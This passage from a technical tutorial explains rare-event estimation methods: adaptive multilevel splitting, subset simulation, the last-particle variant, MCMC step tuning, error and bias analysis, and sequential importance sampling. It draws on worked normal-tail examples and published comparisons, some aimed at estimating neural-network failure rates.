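The same way of choosing levels works for systems that evolve randomly over time. In *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation*, Cérou and Guyader (2007) considered a quantity that tends to drift down to zero and estimated how likely it is to reach a high barrier first. They called their method adaptive multilevel splitting.

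1. Simulate n trajectories from the starting point until each one reaches zero, and record the highest point of each.
2. Keep the k trajectories with the highest peaks. Set the level at the highest peak among the others.
3. Replace each discarded trajectory with a new one that starts at this level and runs until it reaches zero.
4. Repeat until the next level would be at or above the barrier. Multiply k/n by itself once for each level set below the barrier, and then by the fraction of trajectories that reached the barrier.

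The estimate has the same form as in subset simulation, with k/n in place of p0, but the tester needs no Metropolis step to make new cases. This is because the future of such a process depends only on its current position, so a trajectory that starts at the level behaves exactly like one that has just climbed there.

Cérou and Guyader tested this on a random motion with a steady downward drift, starting at a height of 1 with the barrier at 12. The exact probability of reaching the barrier before zero is about 2.4 in ten billion. With 20,000 trajectories, the error was as low as 5%. They also point out that every kind of splitting for continuous motion may give a biased estimate, because a computer follows the path in short time steps and can miss a brief peak between two of them.

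Earlier users of splitting had to fix the levels before the run. One thesis from 2000 recommends spending about 10% of the computation on a trial run to find them. The adaptive method finds the levels and estimates the probability in the same run. Cérou and Guyader's 2014 paper analyzes this method for cases that are complete from the start, such as a fixed set of material strengths. It shows that as the population grows, the variance of the adaptive estimate approaches that of a run with the best possible fixed levels. The only extra computation is sorting the scores, which is usually trivial compared with running a structural model or a neural network. The variance result holds in the limit of large populations, so it does not guarantee that a run with 100 cases will do as well.

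Cérou and Guyader treat "multilevel splitting" and "subset simulation" as two names for one method, and researchers in different fields use different names for nearly identical algorithms. Engineers often keep a tenth of the cases at each level, while Cérou and Guyader give three-quarters as a typical choice.

### The sequential Monte Carlo version

Sequential Monte Carlo is a general scheme for moving a population through a series of distributions by weighting, resampling and changing its members. Subset simulation fits this scheme if each case has a weight of 1 when it passes the new level and 0 otherwise. *Bayesian subset simulation* notes that the inventors of subset simulation did not present it this way. Cérou, del Moral and colleagues (2012) presented it as sequential Monte Carlo in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation*, which connected it to existing theory about interacting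 populations. They were motivated by the watermarking and fingerprinting of digital files, where their results came close to those of an idealized version of the algorithm.

The two versions differ in how they refill the population. Au and Beck run one chain of ten values from each of the 100 seeds and keep every value. In the sequential Monte Carlo version, the tester draws 1,000 cases at random from the 100 survivors, with replacement, so each survivor appears about ten times. The tester then moves each copy separately by one or more Metropolis steps and keeps only its final value.

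With ten steps per copy, a level takes about 10,000 evaluations instead of 900. The extra steps give the copies more chance to move away from their common ancestors, so each case provides more independent information. Webb and colleagues use this version for neural networks, with the number of Metropolis steps as an adjustable setting.

Adaptive levels may also bias the estimate, since the same cases determine both the level and the seeds. Walter's *Moving Particles* (2014) credits Cérou, del Moral and colleagues with showing that they do. But Bréhier and colleagues proved that an adaptive estimate is exactly unbiased if every replacement is an independent draw from above the level, however many cases the tester removes at each step.

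Under these ideal conditions, setting the level at the score of the best discarded case gives no bias. Zuev's midpoint is slightly higher, which raises the estimate by about half a percent per level in the normal example, or 2% over the four levels. The random error of a single run would be about 20% even with independent cases, so the bias matters little in practice there.

### Removing only the worst case

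Adaptive multilevel splitting becomes more precise, for a given population size, as the tester discards fewer cases at each step. The limit is to discard one. In this last-particle variant, the tester starts with N cases, finds the one with the lowest score, and replaces it with a new case whose score is higher than that. The step keeps N − 1 of the N cases, so it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. After M replacements, when every case is above the failure threshold, the estimate is

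(1 − 1/N)^M.

There is no level probability to choose and no final fraction to count. The whole estimate depends on the number of replacements.

Walter explains this number by following a single case. Each move draws a new value at random from the part of the distribution above the current score. The probability of exceeding the new score is therefore the previous probability multiplied by a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number is −1 on average, so reducing the probability from 1 to p takes ln(1/p) moves on average. In the normal example this is 10.4 moves, while direct Monte Carlo needs about 31,600 draws to produce one failure.

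The number of moves for one case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. The total for N cases is also Poisson, with a mean of N × ln(1/p). With N = 1,000, the tester should expect about 10,360 replacements, and exactly 10,360 would give an estimate of 0.999^10,360 = 0.0000315.

The distribution of M is known, so the exact distribution of the estimate is also known for any population size N. According to *Hastings-Metropolis algorithm on Markov chains for small-probability estimation* (2014), the estimate is unbiased and, when N is large, has a simple confidence interval. Its squared relative error is close to ln(1/p)/N, which Bréhier and Lelièvre also give for trajectories with the ideal score. For N = 1,000, the relative error is about 10%.

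With the same number of evaluations, the last-particle method is moderately more accurate than ordinary subset simulation. If every new case were an independent draw and took one evaluation, 4,600 evaluations would allow a last-particle run with about 405 cases and a relative error of 16%, compared with about 20% for subset simulation with p0 = 0.1.

In practice, the tester cannot draw independent cases from above the discarded score, so they copy one of the other cases and move the copy by Metropolis steps, rejecting any candidate that falls to the discarded score or below. Walter uses 20 steps per replacement, so the run with 1,000 cases takes about 208,000 evaluations. Direct Monte Carlo would need about three million for the same 10% error. Walter also found it a bad idea to copy a case that began as a copy of the one being replaced, because the two may still be nearly identical.

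A more serious drawback is that the replacements happen one after another. Ordinary subset simulation can run its 100 chains at once on 100 processors, but the last-particle variant has to finish one replacement before it can identify which case is now the worst. It can therefore take longer even though it uses its evaluations more efficiently.

Walter avoids this by splitting the cases among processors. Ideally, each of the N cases moves independently of the others, so it makes no difference whether they move as one population or several. The tester can give 100 processors ten cases each, run a separate last-particle algorithm on each processor, and add up the replacements to get M. The estimate is then (1 − 1/1,000)^M, as if one processor had handled all 1,000 cases, but each processor makes only about 104 replacements. Walter advises against using fewer than ten cases per processor. Copies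 must come from cases on the same processor, so having fewer to choose from makes the replacements more likely to resemble cases already there.

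## Choosing the settings and working out the error

To run subset simulation, a tester has to choose how the Markov chains move from one case to the next, what fraction of the cases to keep at each level, and how many cases to use. These choices determine how far a single estimate is likely to be from the true failure probability p.

### Why plain Metropolis steps stall

The Metropolis step described earlier works well when a case is a single number, but it can fail when a case has many variables. Suppose a case consists of 100 independent standard normal variables. Its probability density depends only on the sum of their squares, which is typically about 100. If the tester adds a standard normal random amount to each variable, the sum rises to about 200, and the density ratio is typically e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22. A candidate occasionally has a lower sum, but fewer than one in 100,000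 candidates pass the density check. The chain therefore almost never leaves its starting case.

Smaller steps help only a little. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) reviews the theory of how large a Metropolis step should be. With d variables, the best standard deviation for the step is about 2.4/√d, or 0.24 for 100 variables. The chain then accepts about 23% of the candidates, but each one is close to the case before it. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) gives the efficiency of the best step as about 0.331/d, so with 100 variables the chain needs about 300 steps to gain as much information as one independent draw. A chain in subset simulation usually has only nine steps, and a simulated earthquake may have 1,000 variables, which would require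 even more steps.

### Checking one variable at a time

Au and Beck avoided this problem in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* by checking the density of each variable separately. If variable i has the value u_i and the proposed value is v_i, the tester accepts the change with probability

min(1, φ(v_i)/φ(u_i)),

where φ is the standard normal density, and otherwise keeps u_i. The combined candidate then has to pass the current level as usual.

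If the proposed changes have a standard deviation of 1, about 70% pass the density check, so a candidate with 100 variables differs from the current case in about 70 variables. With many variables, the chance that none changes is negligible. Checking each variable separately is valid only if the variables are independent, since the density of the whole case is then the product of the individual densities, so engineers usually start by transforming their variables into independent standard normal ones.

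Each rejected candidate adds a repeat of the current case to the sample. These repeats are necessary because they give the more probable cases their proper share. Papaioannou and colleagues discuss a 2011 algorithm that instead keeps drawing new candidates until one passes the density check, and they show that its samples do not follow the correct distribution.

### Steps that always pass the density check

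Papaioannou and colleagues propose a simpler step for standard normal variables. The tester draws a new standard normal number z_i for each variable and sets

v_i = ρu_i + √(1 − ρ²) z_i,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the correlation between the old value and the new one. This is called conditional Gaussian sampling. If u_i is standard normal, then v_i has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so it is standard normal too. The sum of 100 squares stays near 100 instead of doubling. Moves in the two directions balance exactly, so the density check would accept every candidate and the tester can leave it out. The acceptance rule is just to accept the candidate if it is above the level.

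In the one-variable example with a level of 1.5, a current value of 2.0 and ρ = 0.8 give a normally distributed candidate with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. This candidate passes the level about 57% of the time. The pull from 2.0 back towards zero replaces the density check.

In *On MCMC algorithm for Subset Simulation*, Au shows that this step is a limiting case of the component-wise step, in which infinitely many hidden variables represent each variable. Walter uses the same step in different notation, with a setting equivalent to ρ ≈ 0.96.

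### Steps guided by a gradient

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a case raises the severity score fastest. For a neural network it is usually cheap to compute, so a tester may want to push candidates in that direction. But then a move towards failure is easier to propose than the move back, and the acceptance rule has to correct for this. If q(v|u) is the probability density of proposing v from u, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts v with probability

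min(1, [φ(v) q(u|v)] / [φ(u) q(v|u)])

if v is above the level, and with probability 0 otherwise. Here φ is the density of the whole case.

Suppose the tester in the one-variable example shifts every proposal up by 0.3 and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A candidate of 2.3 from a current value of 2.0 has a density ratio of 0.52, as before. The reverse proposal, from 2.3 to 2.0, is about half as likely as the forward one, so the acceptance probability falls to about 0.26. Leaving out this correction would inflate the estimate, just as skipping the density check does.

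Langevin steps combine a push along the gradient of the log density with random noise and use the same rule. Hamiltonian steps treat the case as a moving object. The tester gives it a random momentum w, follows its motion for a time t, and accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(H_old − H_new)) if it is above the level, where H is the object's total energy. For standard normal variables, the motion has an exact solution, v = u cos t + w sin t, which keeps the energy constant. This is conditional Gaussian sampling with ρ = cos t, so the Hamiltonian method offers something new mainly for other distributions, or when the motion also accounts for the level's boundary.

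### What the acceptance rate shows

The acceptance rate is the share of candidates that become the next case in a chain. A very low rate means the steps are too large and the population is full of repeats. A very high rate usually means the steps are too small, so each case is almost a copy of the one before. Zuev and colleagues tested the component-wise step on two problems with 1,000 variables and recommend a rate between 30% and 50%. The best step size differed between the problems and shrank at higher levels, but the correlation between cases hardly changed when the acceptance rate was near its best value.

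To tune the step size, the algorithm runs a few chains with a standard deviation of 1, then adjusts the size for the next few chains based on the acceptance rate. The step size stays fixed within each chain. For a failure probability of one in a million and 1,000 cases per level, the best step sizes gave a relative error about 20% lower than a fixed standard deviation of 1. With that fixed standard deviation, the same reduction would take about 56% more cases.

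Papaioannou and colleagues aim for an acceptance rate of 44% with conditional Gaussian sampling, raising ρ when the rate is too low and reducing it when too high. They also choose the seeds for each batch of chains at random, because otherwise the changing step size could bias the estimate. For Langevin steps, theory gives a best rate of about 57%, although this result was not derived for sampling above a level. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) shortens the simulated motion if the rate falls below 30%, or below 80% in a version whose trajectories bounce off barriers.

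The chains can move freely around one failure region without reaching another, so a good acceptance rate does not prove that they have sampled every kind of failure.

### The error of one run

The estimate of p is a product of level probabilities, so its squared relative error is roughly the sum of theirs:

δ² ≈ Σ_j (1 − p_j)(1 + γ_j)/(p_j N).

Here p_j is the level probability for level j, and N is the number of cases at each level. Without γ_j, each term is the direct Monte Carlo formula. The factor 1 + γ_j accounts for correlation between cases, since N correlated cases estimate p_j only as precisely as N/(1 + γ_j) independent ones. At the first level γ is zero because the cases are independent draws.

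To calculate γ_j, the tester records whether each case in a chain passes the next level. If c_j(k) is the correlation between the results of two cases k steps apart, then

γ_j = 2 Σ_k (1 − kp0) c_j(k), for k from 1 to 1/p0 − 1.

With p0 = 0.1, each chain has ten cases including its seed. If the cases were independent, γ would be 0. If the chain never moved, every correlation would be 1 and γ would be 9, so 1,000 cases would give no more information than the 100 seeds.

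In the normal-tail example, the run had 1,000 cases per level, four level probabilities of 0.1 and a final one of 0.317. If every γ is zero, the first four terms are 0.009 each and the last is about 0.002. They add up to 0.038, which gives a relative error of about 0.20. If γ is 2 at every level after the first, the sum is

0.009 + 3 × 0.027 + 0.0065 ≈ 0.096,

and the relative error is about 0.31. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 330,000 cases to match this, compared with 4,600 evaluations for subset simulation.

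Results from Zuev and colleagues suggest that γ = 2 is a realistic value. Their method calculates a probability distribution for p from a single run, but it treats the cases as independent. In a problem with 1,000 variables, 1,000 cases per level and a true p of 0.001, this distribution had a relative spread of 16%, while the estimates from 50 runs of subset simulation had a spread of 28%. The error formula gives 28% if γ is about 2.9 at the second and third levels.

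They found the same pattern for a six-storey steel frame in a simulated earthquake. Failure meant that the sideways movement between two floors exceeded 0.5% of the storey height, which had a probability of about 0.009.

| Cases per level | Relative error if cases were independent | Relative error over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 13% |

Even with γ included, the formula tends to underestimate the error, according to Papaioannou and colleagues. It assumes that the chains are independent and that errors at different levels are uncorrelated. But the seeds at one level come from the population at the previous level, so an unrepresentative population can affect several levels in the same direction. If the errors at all levels were perfectly correlated, the relative errors would add up instead of their squares. In the example with γ = 2, this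 would raise the total from 0.31 to 0.67.

### Choosing the level probability

A low p0 means fewer levels but a less precise estimate at each one. To compare the options, assume that every new case is an independent draw and takes one evaluation. Reaching p takes m = ln p/ln p0 levels, and the error formula becomes

δ² = m(1 − p0)/(p0N), so N = m(1 − p0)/(p0δ²).

The seeds have already been evaluated, so each level needs only about N(1 − p0) new evaluations. Multiplying this by the number of levels gives the total cost, if we ignore the slightly higher cost of the first level:

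cost ≈ mN(1 − p0) = [(ln p)²/δ²] × (1 − p0)²/(p0(ln p0)²).

Only the last factor depends on p0. It is 1.53 when p0 is 0.1 and 1.04 when p0 is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as p0 approaches 1. The last-particle method, which replaces one case at a time, comes close to this limit.

On this basis, keeping half the cases at each level would take about a third less computation than keeping a tenth. Yet Zuev and colleagues recommend a p0 between 0.1 and 0.3. They count all N cases at every level towards the computation, including the seeds, so their factor has 1 − p0 in place of (1 − p0)².

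| p0 | Levels needed for p = 0.000001 | Cost factor if seeds are free | Cost factor if seeds count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 1.13 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 19.9 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 131 | 1.00 | 10.01 |

The best value of p0 is about 0.2 when seeds are counted. Using 0.1 instead raises the relative error by only 5% for the same total number of cases, so there is little reason to tune p0 precisely.

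Seeds need no new evaluations, so the third column describes the amount of computation more accurately. But it assumes that new cases are independent of the seeds. With p0 = 0.5, each chain takes a single step per level. Half of the new population consists of seeds and the other half is one step away from them, so neighbouring levels share much of their error. The tester could take more steps for each new case, but every step requires another evaluation. Zuev and colleagues' calculation also has a weakness, since it assumes that the average γ does not depend on p0.

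Parallel computing can also favour a lower p0. Walter considers the sequential Monte Carlo version, in which every new case takes a fixed number of Metropolis steps, say 20. With enough processors to make all the new cases at once, the running time depends only on the number of levels. Estimating a probability of one in a million then takes 120 steps in sequence with p0 = 0.1 and about 400 with p0 = 0.5.

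A very low p0 is a poor choice under either way of counting. With p0 = 0.01 and 1,000 cases, each level leaves only ten seeds. If p0 is no larger than p, there are no intermediate levels and the method becomes direct Monte Carlo.

### One large run or several small ones

The random error falls with the square root of N. In the example with γ = 2, raising N from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the relative error from 31% to about 10%. Averaging ten independent runs of 1,000 gives about the same random error for the same number of evaluations.

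Separate runs show the tester how much the estimates differ. This spread includes the effects of correlations between chains and between levels that the error formula leaves out. A tester who would otherwise do one large run can divide the same computation among several smaller ones, although *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) treats the repeated runs needed to measure the spread as extra computation. The measured spread is uncertain by about a quarter with ten runs and about a tenth with fifty, even if the estimates are normally distributed.

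The tester should average the estimates, not their logarithms. If the estimates have a relative error of 31%, averaging the logarithms and converting back would give a result about 5% too low.

Small runs have fewer seeds, so they are more likely to miss a kind of failure that is rare at the early levels. Averaging them also reduces their random error but not their bias. In the ideal version of the example, the midpoint rule gave a bias of about 2% with 1,000 cases. An average of 400 such runs with γ = 2 would have a random error of about 1.6%, so the bias would no longer be negligible. A single run of 400,000 cases would have the same random error and almost no bias.

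Walter's advice to keep at least ten cases per processor in a last-particle run is based on tests that split 1,000 cases into one group of 1,000, ten groups of 100, and so on down to 1,000 groups of one, with 100 repetitions of each arrangement. One test problem was watermark detection with 20 variables and a failure probability of about 4.7 in 100 billion. The results were almost the same for all arrangements with at least ten cases per group. This finding applies to pooling the replacement counts from all groups into one estimate. It does not show that ordinary subset simulation works with ten cases, which would leave one seed at p0 = 0.1.

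For subset simulation, a reasonable compromise is to make each run large enough for about 100 seeds per level and spend the rest of the budget on repeat runs.

### What mathematicians have proved about bias

Bréhier and colleagues proved that adaptive multilevel splitting is exactly unbiased in what they call the idealized setting, where replacements are independent draws and the scores have a continuous distribution. They note that the calculations of variance and cost depend on this setting, but that a suitably constructed algorithm can also give unbiased estimates in much more general ones. One example is splitting random trajectories, which needs no Metropolis steps.

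Subset simulation as engineers normally run it has a bias of order 1/N, so using ten times as many cases reduces the bias about tenfold. Papaioannou and colleagues attribute the bias to the adaptive levels and to the seeds, which link the estimates at successive levels. They consider it negligible compared with the random error of a run, which falls only about threefold when N rises tenfold.

### When an estimate is approximately normal

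Under a central limit theorem, the random error of an estimate approaches a normal distribution as the population grows, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. Cérou and Guyader proved such a theorem for adaptive splitting that keeps a fixed fraction of cases at each level. Their theorem is especially relevant in practice because it allows Metropolis steps and does not require independent replacements.

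It also shows that, for a large N, the squared relative error cannot fall below the sum for independent cases, however good the steps are. That sum is 0.038 in the normal-tail example. Poor mixing adds further terms, which measure how much the chance of eventually reaching failure still differs from one case in the population to another. If the chains easily reach failure from some cases but not from others, the estimate depends on how many of each the population happens to contain. These terms disappear if every step produces a case independent of the previous one.

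Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, studied the case where the number of discarded cases, k, stays fixed as the population size n grows. The squared relative error then approaches the last-particle value, −ln(p)/n, whatever k is, so a tester could calculate a 95% confidence interval from a single run as

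p̂ ± 1.96 p̂ √(−ln(p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the estimate. They warn that nobody knows how quickly the distribution becomes normal, and that the speed may depend on both p and k.

This matters for small populations. With n = 10 and p̂ = 0.0000317, the interval would extend below zero. Walter instead uses the logarithm of the estimate, which for the last-particle method is close to normal when there are at least ten cases and p is at most 0.001. The resulting approximate interval is very wide, from about a seventh of the estimate to seven times the estimate, but it contains only possible values.

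*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Bréhier, 2015) shows that, in the idealized setting, the chance of missing p by more than a fixed margin shrinks exponentially as the population grows, and faster than for direct Monte Carlo with the same number of initial cases. The comparison does not count the extra cases that splitting generates.

### Where real runs break the assumptions

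Real runs most often violate the assumption of independent replacement. Metropolis steps produce correlated cases, and the results for the idealized setting hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps. A confidence interval based on −ln(p)/n is therefore too narrow if the chains are short. Cérou and Guyader's theorem covers correlated cases, but only for large populations, and the tester has to estimate the extra variance from the run. If the chains have never reached one of the failure regions, the tester can't detect the missing variance from their recorded correlations.

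The theorems also assume that scores vary continuously. Cérou and Guyader require the score to have a continuous, positive density at each level. They also place some conditions on the steps, which they show hold in common cases, such as a Gaussian example. A score with only a few possible values violates the density requirement, because many cases can tie at a level. In *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, Chan, Papaioannou and Straub examine this problem in networks whose components either work or fail. Standard subset simulation, with a fixed p0 and a fixed number of cases per level, can perform badly on such networks, so they developed a version that adapts these settings during the run.

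## Sequential importance sampling and how it differs

Subset simulation uses a sharp cut-off at each intermediate level. The tester keeps cases above the level as seeds and discards those below it, even if they fall just short. Sequential importance sampling makes the cut-off gradual, so every case has some chance of surviving, and more severe cases have a higher chance. Statisticians developed the method for Bayesian calculations. *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Papaioannou, Papadimitriou and Straub, 2016) adapted it to engineering failures.

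### Smoothing the failure boundary

Engineers often describe a case by the margin g that it has left before it fails, so failure means that g is zero or less. In the normal-tail example, where a case fails if x exceeds 4, the margin is g = 4 − x. The failure indicator I jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Papaioannou, Papadimitriou and Straub replace it with

Φ(−g/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and σ sets how gradual the change is. A case exactly on the boundary scores 0.5 whatever σ is. With σ = 3, x = 2 scores 0.25 and x = 0 scores 0.09. With σ = 0.4, x = 2 scores about 0.0000003 and x = 5 scores 0.994, so the function is already close to the true indicator.

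The average of this function over the reference distribution is a smoothed failure probability. In the example, smoothing has the same effect as adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to x before checking whether it exceeds 4. The sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the smoothed probability is

P(σ) = Φ(−4/√(1 + σ²)).

This is 0.103 for σ = 3, and it falls to the true value of 0.0000317 as σ approaches zero.

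### Weighting, resampling and moving

A run goes as follows.

1. Draw N cases from the reference distribution and calculate their margins.
2. Choose a first value σ₁ and give each case the weight w₁ = Φ(−g/σ₁). The average weight estimates P(σ₁).
3. Draw a new population from the old one, with replacement, choosing each case with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Move the chosen cases by MCMC steps that preserve the smoothed distribution for σ₁.
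5. Choose a smaller σ₂ and give each case the weight w₂ = Φ(−g/σ₂)/Φ(−g/σ₁). The average weight estimates P(σ₂)/P(σ₁). Return to step 3 and continue in the same way.

With σ₁ = 3, a case at x = 2 is about three times as likely to be chosen as a case at x = 0, and 11 times as likely as one at x = −2. Resampling alone would soon fill the population with copies of a few cases. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* explains that the MCMC moves keep the weight from accumulating on those few cases.

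The moves can use the conditional Gaussian step from subset simulation, which always passes the density check. The only remaining test compares the smoothed indicators of the candidate v and the current case u, and the tester accepts v with probability

min(1, Φ(−g(v)/σ)/Φ(−g(u)/σ)).

With σ = 1.5, a move from x = 3 down to x = 2.5 has an acceptance probability of 0.63. In subset simulation with a level at 2.6, the tester would always reject the same move. *Sequential Importance Sampling for reliability analysis*, a MATLAB and Python package from the Technical University of Munich, offers this step and another that draws candidates from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the current cases.

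### Choosing the next σ

If σ falls too far in one step, almost every weight is close to zero and a handful of cases determine the average, a problem called weight degeneracy. To avoid it, the tester chooses σ so that the coefficient of variation of the weights, δ_w, matches a target. The margins are already known, so trying different values of σ requires no new evaluations.

N weighted cases provide about as much information as N/(1 + δ_w²) equally weighted ones, a number called the effective sample size. In *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability*, a shorter paper on the same method, Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou set the target for δ_w at 1.5, which gives an effective sample size of about 308 for 1,000 weighted cases.

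When a tenth of the cases pass a level in subset simulation, the all-or-nothing weights have a coefficient of variation of 3, and the effective sample size equals the number of seeds, 100. A lower target coefficient of variation makes each step more reliable but requires more steps.

### The final correction

Even the last smoothed distribution includes some cases that have not failed. The tester corrects for this by weighting each failure in the final population by 1/Φ(−g/σ_M), where σ_M is the last σ, and every other case by zero. With σ_M = 0.4, a failure at x = 4 has a weight of 2, one at x = 4.4 has a weight of about 1.19, and a much more severe one has a weight very close to 1.

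The estimate is the product of all the average weights:

estimate of p = w̄₁ × w̄₂ × … × w̄_M × (1/N) Σ I(x_k)/Φ(−g(x_k)/σ_M),

where w̄_j is the average weight at step j and the sum covers the final population. The run stops when the coefficient of variation of the correction weights falls below the target.

For the normal-tail example with four values of σ, the averages in an ideal run are:

| σ | Smoothed probability | Average weight | Coefficient of variation of the weights |
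|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.0132 | 0.129 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.00089 | 0.067 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.00010 | 0.114 | 2.1 |
| True failure | 0.0000317 | 0.310 | 2.0 |

Multiplying the values in the third column gives 0.0000317. Without the final correction, the estimate would be 0.00010, more than three times too high. A run with a target of 1.5 would instead start at σ ≈ 1.7, take smaller steps after that, and go below 0.4 before stopping.

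If each population had 1,000 independent cases, the sum of the squared coefficients of variation in the last column, divided by 1,000, would give the squared relative error. The relative error would then be about 12%, compared with 20% for subset simulation with the same number of populations. Gradual weights lose less information than a cut-off that discards nine cases in ten. But cases produced by MCMC are correlated, and in published tests the advantage mostly disappears.

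### What each method needs from the severity score

Subset simulation uses only the order of the scores, whereas sequential importance sampling uses the size of the margin. Cubing every score and the failure threshold would leave subset simulation's levels, seeds and estimate essentially unchanged. In sequential importance sampling, cubing the margins would change every weight and every intermediate distribution, although multiplying every margin by ten would make no difference because σ adjusts to match. Subset simulation is therefore better suited to a language-model grader that reliably ranks answers from harmless to harmful but whose grades are not equally spaced.

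Sequential importance sampling doesn't need a special rule for tied scores, because tied cases get equal weights. But a yes-or-no label is still not enough for either this method or subset simulation.

The tester also has to choose the failure threshold before starting, since every smoothed indicator is centred on it. Subset simulation produces the probability of exceeding each lower threshold along the way. *Relaxation-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* notes that the intermediate probabilities from sequential importance sampling have no such direct use. However, the tester can differentiate the smooth indicator to calculate how sensitive the failure probability is to each input.

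The weights have Φ(−g/σ) in the denominator, which can cause numerical trouble when Φ(−g/σ) is very small. With g = 4 and σ = 0.4, it is about 10^−23. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) reports tests in which a logistic curve gave more stable estimates than Φ when there were few samples at each level.

### Seeds that are only approximately right

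In subset simulation, the samples that pass a level's threshold already follow the next level's distribution, so every value in a chain started from them is usable. Sequential importance sampling resamples by weight, so its starting samples follow the next distribution only approximately, though the approximation improves as the population grows. Its chains therefore need some steps to settle.

Papaioannou and colleagues measured the effect on two problems with two variables each. In the first, failures form a single region with a probability of 0.0042. In the second, they form four regions with a total probability of 0.0022. With the settings used, subset simulation (with a level probability of 0.1) and the basic form of sequential importance sampling needed the same average number of evaluations. The table shows the relative error over 500 runs with 1,000 cases per level.

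| Method | One failure region | Four failure regions |
|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 19% | 23% |
| Sequential importance sampling, 1,000 chains of one step | 29% | 49% |
| Sequential importance sampling, 100 chains of ten steps | 19% | 21% |
| Sequential importance sampling, 100 chains of 15 steps, first five discarded | 16% | 17% |

The one-step version was standard in statistics but did much worse than subset simulation. With 100 longer chains, the two methods were about equally accurate. Discarding the first five steps reduced the error further but took 50% more evaluations per level. Using those extra evaluations to enlarge the population would also have reduced a 21% error to about 17%, so discarding the steps had no clear benefit.

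These failures are common enough to estimate with direct Monte Carlo. On the first problem, it would need about 6,600 cases for a 19% error, compared with about 2,800 evaluations for subset simulation. The test therefore compares subset simulation with sequential importance sampling, but provides little evidence of how either performs when the failure probability is one in a million.

### Harder problems with 150 variables

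In *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation*, Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2019) compared the methods on two problems with rarer failures and 150 variables. One concerned a diffusion equation and had a failure probability of 0.00015. The other was a simplified radioactive waste problem, in which failure means that groundwater carries a particle out of a region too quickly. Its failure probability was about 0.00000047, estimated by averaging 100 large runs of subset simulation.

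With conditional Gaussian steps, sequential importance sampling was as accurate as subset simulation on both problems but took more computation. Wagner and colleagues used targets between 0.25 and 1 for the spread of the weights, which correspond to effective sample sizes of 94% to 50%. Targets this low require many small steps, which probably explains part of the extra computation. In the earlier tests, with a target of 1.5, sequential importance sampling took about as much computation as subset simulation.

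They also tried drawing MCMC candidates independently of the current case, from a distribution fitted to the weighted population. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects for a poor fit, although the chains may then reject many candidates. This version was more accurate than subset simulation on both problems, but it again used more computation.

Sequential importance sampling had a clearer advantage when Wagner and colleagues combined coarse-grid and fine-grid versions of the same physical model. They ran the early steps on a coarse grid and moved to finer grids as the population approached failure, which reduced the computation by about 61%. Changing grids complicates subset simulation because a case that passes a level on the fine grid may fail to pass it on the coarse one, so the levels are no longer nested and the estimate needs an extra correction. Sequential importance sampling uses a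 smoothed distribution that gives every case some probability, so the population can move from one grid to the next by ordinary reweighting. On the groundwater problem, with a target of 1, the combined method was more accurate than the equivalent form of subset simulation and took less computation. On the diffusion problem, it was more efficient only with the fitted candidates.

A tester could use the same approach with a small neural network in place of the coarse grid, as long as its margins resemble those of the network under test.

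### Several failure regions

Papaioannou and colleagues found all four failure regions in their second problem in a run with 1,000 cases per level. This was a fairly easy test, because even the two smaller regions each contain about a tenth of the failure probability. Like subset simulation, the method can lose a region if few early cases lead to it. Smoothing helps while σ is large, because chains can move between regions through safe cases. When σ is small, those safe cases have almost no weight, so the chains stay in their own regions.

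### How many variables make weights degenerate

With the smoothed indicator, consecutive intermediate distributions contain the same reference density, so it cancels from the weights. The weights then depend only on the margin and σ, so adding input variables does not by itself make them more uneven.

Another approach keeps the failure boundary fixed and makes extreme inputs more common. In the normal-tail example, doubling the standard deviation raises the failure probability from 0.0000317 to 0.023. The tester can estimate that larger probability and then reduce the standard deviation in steps, reweighting the samples each time. *Relaxation-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* calls this annealed importance sampling and reports that it is remarkably efficient with few variables but may not work with many.

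This happens because every variable now contributes its own density ratio. With 1,000 samples, a sampling distribution that is 20% too wide in one variable gives an effective sample size of about 950. If it is 20% too wide in each of 150 independent variables, the effective sample size is less than one.

*Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)* (2022) describes a method that avoids much of this problem. For each sampled direction, the algorithm finds how far from the centre failure begins, and an exact formula gives the probability of being at least that far out. The algorithm therefore only has to reweight the directions as the standard deviation falls.

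### Two methods with one name

Outside engineering, "sequential importance sampling" often refers to a method used in filtering, where researchers estimate a hidden quantity that changes over time, such as the position of an aircraft from noisy radar readings. They simulate many possible paths, extend each one after every reading, and multiply its weight by a factor that depends on how well the new position fits the reading. The paths get longer with every step, whereas Papaioannou and colleagues' method keeps the same variables throughout and changes only their distribution.

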